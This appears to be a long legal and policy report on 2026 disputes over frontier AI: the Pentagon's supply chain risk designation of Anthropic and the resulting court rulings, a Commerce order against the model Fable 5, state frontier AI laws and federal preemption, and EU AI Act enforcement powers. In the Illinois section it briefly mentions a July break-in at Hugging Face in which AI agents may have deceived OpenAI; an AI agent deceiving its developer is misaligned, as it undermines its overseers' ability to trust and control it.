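On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he might label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

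#### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged it under both on 9 March, but had to do so in different courts. One statute, a procurement law, requires challenges to be filed within 60 days of notice in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic brought its other claims before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

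| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
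| Interim ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: for the government |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government |

Lin's case also covered Trump's ban on agencies using Claude and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit case covered only the § 4713 designation.

#### Why the interim rulings differed

Lin granted a preliminary injunction after 17 days. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which would violate the First Amendment. She also thought § 3252 did not allow officials to treat an American company as a potential saboteur for openly insisting on contract terms. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) suspended all three measures but left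 the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. Lin delayed the order's effect for seven days. The government appealed on 2 April, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026).

Six days later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Its *Order* (2026) called the questions about § 4713 "novel and difficult" and did not say who was likely to win. Instead, the judges compared the harms. They accepted that Anthropic would lose money it could never recover, but noted that its chief executive had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. They saw no evidence that the company had stopped expressing its views during the lawsuit. They weighed Anthropic's harms against the fact that suspending the designation would have involved judges in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

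The two courts were therefore answering different questions. Lin considered much broader measures, including one that could have cut Anthropic off from any company with a defence contract, and she first asked whether they were lawful. The D.C. Circuit considered a ban limited to work for the Pentagon and ruled on the balance of harms alone.

The D.C. Circuit may have overstated the burden on the military, since Lin's order shows that a court can suspend a designation without making the Pentagon keep a supplier. But a stay would have let contractors use Claude in defence work until officials changed the relevant contracts, which could have taken some time. Politics does not explain the court's refusal to grant a stay very well, because Judge Karen Henderson, who sided with Anthropic in September, did not record a dissent in April.

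#### The final rulings

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. Much of the Pentagon's case depended on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, finished after two of the three measures had been announced. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government later backed away from the claim that the company had any access to models it had delivered. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

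In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that Anthropic's motives do not matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because § 3252 requires hostile intent and § 4713 does not. Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the other acts listed.

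The rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had removed Claude because of a contract dispute. The broader measures in Lin's case made retaliation easier to infer, but the courts also interpreted the dispute differently. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the government acted. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the D.C. Circuit thought a hearing afterward was enough because officials had a legitimate need to move quickly.

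The September ruling also affects who controls a model's safety. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and under Katsas's reading the Pentagon can treat such training as a reason to exclude a supplier. National Law Review warns that the Pentagon might be able to exclude an ordinary software company too, because such a company can push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. A developer could still sell a restricted model to the public, but if it wanted defence contracts, it would have a reason to let the Pentagon set the model's limits.

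#### The position now

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling prevents it from enforcing the broader bans. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only once to create risks for Anthropic and for contractors that use Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, including before all of its active judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court is willing to reverse such rulings, but three are too few for a confident prediction.

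### Could a court have reviewed the Fable 5 order?

The designation affected only sales connected with the government, whereas Commerce's June order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. Anthropic did not sue over that order, and its customer Legion LegalTech dropped its case after access returned.

A judge ruling on the order would first have had to deal with 50 U.S.C. § 4821, which exempts export-control functions from the main procedural requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and from its provisions on judicial review. Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the APA, which lets a court set aside an action if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure or had no reasonable explanation.

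Many of the best objections to the order are ordinary APA arguments. Commerce apparently held no comment period, gave no reasons in its letter, and left comparable models alone. A court might have been unable to consider these points, because § 4821 exempts export controls from the APA. Congress had a sensible reason for the exemption, since export officials may need to act quickly on secret intelligence. But Congress wrote it for controls on goods and technology going abroad, and Commerce used those controls in a way that took a product from American customers.

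A plaintiff could still argue that Commerce had acted *ultra vires* (entirely outside its powers), but such claims are very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" and required a violation of a specific statutory prohibition, not just a mistaken reading of the law. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit rejected an *ultra vires* claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. Commerce had restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the export control statute did not cover human rights abuses. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most points, rejected its *ultra vires* claim.

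The argument that using an online model is not an export would therefore face a harder test than it should. Anthropic would win an APA case if its reading of the law was better than the government's, but Commerce might win an *ultra vires* case with a worse reading, as long as the law did not plainly forbid that reading.

Constitutional claims would be easier to bring. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring such claims even though he could not challenge his dismissal under the statute. Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court, and § 4821 does not mention them.

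Anthropic could have argued that it deserved a hearing before Commerce shut down its product, or at least very soon afterwards. It could also have alleged retaliation. Just Security reported speculation in June that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The evidence of retaliation is weaker than in Lin's case. Nobody has published a statement from Commerce attacking the company's opinions, and the department lifted the order after Anthropic improved its safeguards, which suggests the security concern was real.

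Commerce's withdrawal of the controls after 18 days did not necessarily make the dispute moot. Commerce had reserved the right to restore them, so Legion could have relied on *Fikre*. Courts may also continue with a case if the challenged action is too short-lived to be fully litigated and the same plaintiff is reasonably likely to face it again. But Legion had its service back, and Anthropic had just made an agreement with the officials it would have been suing.

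### The arguments in a future case

#### What a statute allows

For forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's experience.

Citing *Loper Bright*, a developer would argue that a court should give no special weight to Commerce's claim that answering a foreign customer's question is an export, especially since the bureau had long treated remote use of software differently. The government has two good replies. Congress can still give officials discretion, as it does in many export statutes, and *Loper Bright* rests largely on the APA, which does not apply to export-control functions. A court's independent reading also does not always help the company. The D.C. Circuit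 decided for itself what "manipulate" meant and still ruled against Anthropic.

*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the ruling against Trump's IEEPA tariffs, would help a developer more directly if a president used emergency economic powers. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. A developer could similarly argue that a power to regulate foreign transactions does not include a power to license AI models for Americans.

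The government would answer that tariffs are a special case because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, whereas IEEPA exists to block foreign transactions. It could add that only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great economic or political importance. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. This reply is strong for a ban on sales to named foreign buyers but weak for a ban on domestic sales.

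#### National security

The government's strongest argument for deference is that officials can see intelligence that judges cannot easily evaluate, and that a judge who wrongly allows the release of a dangerous model may do harm that no later ruling can undo. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

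A developer's best answer is that judges should defer only to a security judgement that officials have actually made. Lin found it hard to believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage, because it had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude and kept negotiating after the designation. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. Officials can reduce the risk that a judge will refuse to defer to them by recording their evidence before they act. In the Fable 5 case, they could have shown a judge the Amazon findings and asked the Commerce Department's testers to explain them. That would have made deference much easier to justify, even if Anthropic's experts disagreed.

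#### Whether a model is speech

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Export rules treated such programs much like weapons and required a licence. He sued in 1995, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning speakers needed official permission before they could speak. The system also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or adequate review by a court.

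An is-informed letter has similar defects. Lutnick's letter set no clear standard for the models that Anthropic could offer, and Congress had barred ordinary judicial review. A developer such as Anthropic could also argue that customers have a right to receive information and that its model's answers reflect its own choices about what to tell them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about users' posts as protected expression.

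But *Bernstein* is a weak precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the full court ruled. The panel also relied on the fact that people can read source code, but nobody reads a model's weights to learn its developer's ideas, and most Fable 5 customers never receive the weights. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

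The government's best argument is that it is restricting what a model can do rather than the text it produces. A model that breaks into a bank's network is performing a task, even if it does so by writing code. Courts apply a more lenient test to laws that affect speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The Supreme Court assumed that at least this test applied when it upheld the TikTok law. A restriction on hacking help would have a good chance of passing it. A ban on the whole model would be harder to defend, because most of the model's output is harmless text, some of it about politics, science or art.

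### Do courts act too late?

Courts have been quick in some disputes and slow in others. The times in the table run from the day the government acted or its measure took effect.

| Government action | First ruling on whether to block it | Ruling on whether it was lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Truman's seizure of steel mills, April 1952 | 21 days: blocked, but the government kept the mills during its appeal | 55 days: unlawful |
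| Commerce's ban on new TikTok downloads, September 2020 | 9 days: blocked | None |
| Trump's first emergency tariffs, February 2025 | About 4 months: blocked, but the tariffs continued during appeals | About a year: unlawful |
| Trump's and Hegseth's bans on Anthropic, February 2026 | 27 days: blocked | 181 days: unlawful |
| The § 4713 designation, March 2026 | 36 days: not blocked | 206 days: lawful |
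| The order against Fable 5, June 2026 | None before Commerce withdrew it after 18 days | None |

The TikTok ruling was the fastest partly because Commerce announced the ban's start date in advance, so the company could get a ruling before it lost any users. Commerce gave Anthropic no such notice in June. If Anthropic had sued on the evening it received the letter and a judge had moved as quickly as Lin, the injunction would have come on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the order. With the seven-day delay Lin imposed, it would have taken effect on 6 July.

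A judge could have issued a temporary restraining order much sooner. But she would have had to decide within days, with little time to hear from experts, whether a model that officials considered a hacking threat should be made public again. Many judges would hesitate to do that, particularly after the D.C. Circuit's April decision.

The view that courts act too late is therefore largely right about restrictions that last a few weeks, but less convincing for longer ones. Lin's injunction came within a month of Trump's government-wide ban, long before the end of the six-month phase-out he had given the Pentagon. Timing was also not the main reason Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, because the court eventually decided that the designation was lawful.

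Courts can limit how long officials keep a model off the market more easily than they can prevent the initial interruption, so they are much less of a constraint on officials who want only a short delay. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, while Judge Lin took 17 days to issue her first ruling.

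## What state governments can require, and whether Washington can override them

California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since 1 January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. A state can regulate companies that sell to its residents without waiting for Congress to act, but it can't license exports or decide what the Pentagon buys.

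One state's law can affect customers nationwide because developers usually release a single version of a model for the whole country. Training a separate version for California would be expensive, and blocking Californians would give up the largest state market. Safety reports are even harder to confine to one state because anyone can read them online. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard.

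California has long had similar influence over cars. The federal Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but California can apply for a waiver, and other states may then copy its rules. In June 2025 Congress and Trump cancelled the waivers for several of California's recent standards. California needs no waiver to regulate frontier developers, because Congress has never barred states from doing so.

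### The frontier laws compared

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois borrowed many of its provisions from the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A second California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of outside assessment.

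| Law | Duties at or before release | Who enforces it | Maximum civil penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a report on the model; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, and large developers register with the state | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
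| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same, and large developers file a disclosure statement | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; frameworks and yearly audits from 1 January 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | None | A state agency designates the assessors | None for developers | 1 January 2027; the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up the system |

The Illinois penalties come from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, which adds that private citizens cannot sue under the act.

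#### Whether a state official can stop a release

None of these laws lets an official refuse permission for a release. Illinois comes closest. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The state's emergency management agency does not have to find the model safe, so a developer that had filed and paid could release a model even if state officials considered it dangerous.

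Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition.

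The laws can still turn a developer's own promise into a legal limit on release. California and Illinois require a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. If the framework says the company won't release a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard, doing so breaks the law. But the company can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so a company racing a competitor might prefer to pay. A public finding that the company ignored its own safety policy may be a greater deterrent, because it would help anyone who later sued.

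#### What the states will learn

Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, which has no general legal right to receive them from developers.

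But the definitions are narrow. Illinois counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Commerce restricted Fable 5 largely because it might help human hackers, a danger the Illinois definition mostly leaves out. The July break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified as a critical safety incident. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, so its status would have depended largely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

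From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on its findings. It checks whether the developer has followed the law and the developer's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Six developers have already promised Trump to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but Illinois will be able to penalise a company that fails to hire one.

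An early version of California's SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify models and withdraw certification from those that failed their requirements. In lawsuits, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The enacted version instead requires a state agency to designate expert assessors and convene working groups on standards, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as voluntary, so a developer can release a model that no assessor has seen.

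### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute can preempt (displace) state law. Congress can do this expressly, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

A court can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what the federal one is meant to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not use state law to hold Honda liable for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints. No such conflict is obvious for frontier models, since the federal testing framework is voluntary and a developer can take part in it and also publish a report for California.

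As *Geier* shows, a federal regulation can preempt state law just as a statute can, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave up most of its authority over how broadband companies treat internet traffic and told states not to regulate it either. The D.C. Circuit threw out the blanket ban on state rules in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), because an agency without authority to regulate the practice could not stop states from regulating it.

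An executive order is weaker still, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation authorised by one. In 2005 George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the president could not turn the ruling into binding domestic law by himself. Trump's preference for light regulation of AI has even less legal support, since it does not rest on a treaty. As Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains, the administration wants the kind of uniformity that Congress created for airlines, but without Congress acting.

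### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order on a national AI framework after attempts to pass a ban on state AI laws in Congress failed. The order left every state law in force. It directed officials to challenge those laws, consider grant conditions, explore federal standards and ask Congress for a statute.

The Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to a memorandum quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). A separate, newer group coordinates the department's own AI enforcement, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

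The department's two best-known court actions against state AI laws both support xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and neither concerns frontier safety. One is in Colorado, and the other is in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create realistic nude images from ordinary pictures. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement supporting xAI in the Minnesota case in August. On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue after the ban was enacted. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge did not discuss whether the ban was likely to be unconstitutional, and that xAI has appealed.

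States are more exposed to the funding threat, because many depend on federal grants. The order gave Commerce 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to set terms that would deny states with such laws some leftover money from a broadband programme. It also told other agencies to consider conditions on their own grants. An agency can impose only conditions that Congress has allowed, and courts expect them to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the money. A law about AI safety audits has little to do with rural broadband. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that he would sue if the administration withheld funds (*Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*). No state appears to have lost money over a frontier safety law yet, but a legislature with a tight budget may still take the threat seriously.

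The order also asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. On paper, this is the greatest threat to SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. But the FCC regulates communications, and after *Mozilla* it would need a statute that covers AI developers to preempt state rules. The order directed the FTC to explain when state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs force them to deceive customers. That theory doesn't fit a law that requires developers to publish safety reports but doesn't regulate their models' answers. Neither commission appears to have issued a binding rule that displaces a state frontier law. In July the administration made a proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets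 state AI laws over ideology*).

Congress has not passed the national standard that Trump requested, and preemption clauses remain in drafts and pending bills. It also has not passed Senator Ed Markey's bill to stop agencies from spending money to carry out the order. Without action from Congress, the states' laws and Trump's task force both remain in place.

### The Colorado lawsuit

The first court test of the order involved Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Only the state attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

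xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out the company's four theories:

- The law violated the First Amendment by making xAI change what its chatbot, Grok, tells people, and by forcing the company to publish information about bias.
- It regulated development outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices, and so burdened interstate commerce.
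- Its key terms were too vague for a company to know what they required.
- It denied equal protection, because it prohibited some unequal treatment but exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that the law itself caused discrimination, because a company worried about liability would adjust its system whenever results differed between racial or other groups.

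Colorado has not had to answer these claims in detail, because the two sides agreed to pause the case almost immediately. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic state senator who sponsored the law, had defended it in 2024 by saying that many systems have built-in biases that can easily lead to discrimination in housing and hiring, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). Weiser had to defend the law, though he had earlier joined other Democrats in urging the legislature to delay it, and xAI quoted their reservations in its complaint, as KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports.

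On 27 April a magistrate judge approved the pause. Colorado may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement law enacted in the same session.

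Colorado enacted a narrower replacement for its AI Act on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the "high-risk" category and concentrates on transparency and consumers' rights when automated tools influence important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state cannot enforce it until the pause on enforcement ends. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October. By mid-November, the court docket showed no injunction request and no ruling on the lawsuit's constitutional claims.

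The administration got much of what it wanted without winning in court, but it is less clear how much it contributed to that outcome. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, legislators had already postponed it, and his working group proposed a narrower version three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but Colorado was already backing away from the law.

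#### Why the case may not help against frontier laws

A ruling for xAI on equal protection would do little to weaken SB 53 or its counterparts, because they do not tell developers how to treat racial or other groups. The Justice Department would also find it harder to join a challenge to these laws. It entered the Colorado case under a civil rights statute that gives the United States an automatic right to intervene in equal protection lawsuits of general public importance. In a dispute about safety reports, it would have to do something else, such as file its own suit or get the judge's permission to intervene.

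The First Amendment argument carries over better. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer might object that requiring a safety framework likewise forces it to state opinions on a disputed subject. California could reply that it wants information about a product's risks, as it might from a chemical company, rather than a position on a political controversy. The chemical company seems the better comparison for test results, though perhaps not for a developer's general account of catastrophic risk.

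The interstate commerce argument looks weaker. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. It rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a single national rule argue that overlapping state laws waste money and slow American companies in their competition with China. At the December signing, Trump said companies could "forget it" if they had to get approvals from 50 states. No state frontier law requires an approval, and the three main ones are so alike that a developer can reuse most of its paperwork. But they are starting to diverge. Illinois requires audits, and a fourth state could require a different audit of the same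 model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork.

State regulation also raises a democratic objection. If developers apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, legislators in California or Illinois make decisions for people in Florida who cannot vote them out. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, which is a good reason for the federal government to handle them.

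The usual argument for state experimentation, that other states can see what works before they copy it, is weaker for frontier models than for most policies. Every state gets the same models from developers following the same rules, so nobody can compare a regulated state with an unregulated one. States can still learn from one another about procedure, such as whether 72 hours is long enough to write a useful incident report.

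The stronger argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a federal one. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarises critics' fears that the administration's approach weakens accountability in favour of rapid commercialisation. Preempting state laws without imposing federal duties would leave developers with only voluntary commitments. Illinois has tried to avoid a permanent conflict by letting developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the state finds it at least substantially equivalent. The September accord would probably not qualify, because it has no comparable incident-reporting rules.

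State laws also change the bargaining in Congress. Before 2026, a developer that disliked a federal safety bill could hope it would fail and leave the company with no duties. Now the developer would still face state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Romer and Rosenthal's budget model suggests that legislators who sympathise with developers should accept stricter federal rules than before, as long as they replace the state ones.

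### Governors and attorneys general

Governors can limit what a legislature passes, as Newsom and Hochul did with the proposed bans on dangerous releases, or accept it, as JB Pritzker did with Illinois' audits. They can also slow an existing law, as Polis did with his working group.

An attorney general has even more discretion once a law is in force. If she alone can enforce it and she decides not to, no resident can enforce it in her place. Weiser, for example, agreed not to enforce a law that the legislature had not yet repealed.

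State attorneys general also have powers that predate AI laws, including authority to supervise charities. Because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to oppose the company's 2025 restructuring plan. They let it proceed after OpenAI agreed to several conditions, including that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. No state frontier law provides that power. The company's own directors hold it, and neither attorney general can order a halt.

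More states may use such powers in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Democrats increased their governorships to 30 and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. WilmerHale advises AI companies to assess their legal exposure in states with new attorneys general. None of those five states has a frontier law like California's, so for now their attorneys general would have to rely on broader laws, such as those against deceptive business practices.

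## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China divide these decisions

The Commerce Department used a 2018 export law against Fable 5 because Congress had never passed a law on releasing frontier models. The separation of powers might explain this, since a president who cannot easily get a new law through Congress has a reason to stretch an old one. But officials under other constitutions may also lack a suitable law, or may prefer private requests to public rules.

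The European Union divides lawmaking among three institutions. In the United Kingdom, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can rely on its votes. In China, the Communist Party leads the legislature, the ministries and the courts. As a rough test, if something that happened in Washington also happens in London or Beijing, it probably does not depend on the separation of powers.

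### The European Union

#### Proposing the rules

In nearly all cases, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal on liability for harm from AI. Some members of Parliament wanted to keep working on the proposal, but they could not introduce their own version.

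The Commission has much less control over a proposal once it has made one, because Parliament and the Council can amend it, unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's setter model. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the act's term for a category that includes frontier models. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added these rules, which give the Commission its powers over frontier models, although France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 for relying on codes of conduct.

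In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved an amended text on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Subject | What the Commission proposed | What Parliament and the Council adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools | 6 or 12 months after the Commission decided that technical standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
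| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Governments and the Commission would encourage companies to improve it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | A ban from 2 December 2026 |
| The AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those in very large online platforms | Much the same, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border management |

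The Commission proposed that it should decide when the countdown for high-risk systems began. Parliament's committees thought this created unacceptable uncertainty and voted 101 to 9 to adopt a report calling for fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). The ban on intimate images followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, as Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports. One of Parliament's negotiators called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement published in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

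The Commission still got most of what it wanted. The Council said in a statement, reposted by the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY, that it and Parliament had "broadly maintained the thrust" of the proposal. The deadline helped the Commission because, without an agreement, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, before companies had the standards they needed to comply. Legislators who disliked parts of the proposal therefore had a poor alternative to an agreement, but they could amend the text instead of accepting all of it.

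#### Stopping a release

The EU does not require official approval before a developer releases a frontier model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission when it knows it is building such a model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

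Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The European Commission's online text of the act sets out its main powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

- It can demand documents and other information.
- It can evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives, and can ask for access to the source code.
- It can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.
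- It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act calls even a recall a "request", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, compared with $3 million under the Illinois law. Under Article 93, the Commission can also make a developer's safety commitments legally binding, which nobody in the US government can do with the promises in Trump's September accord.

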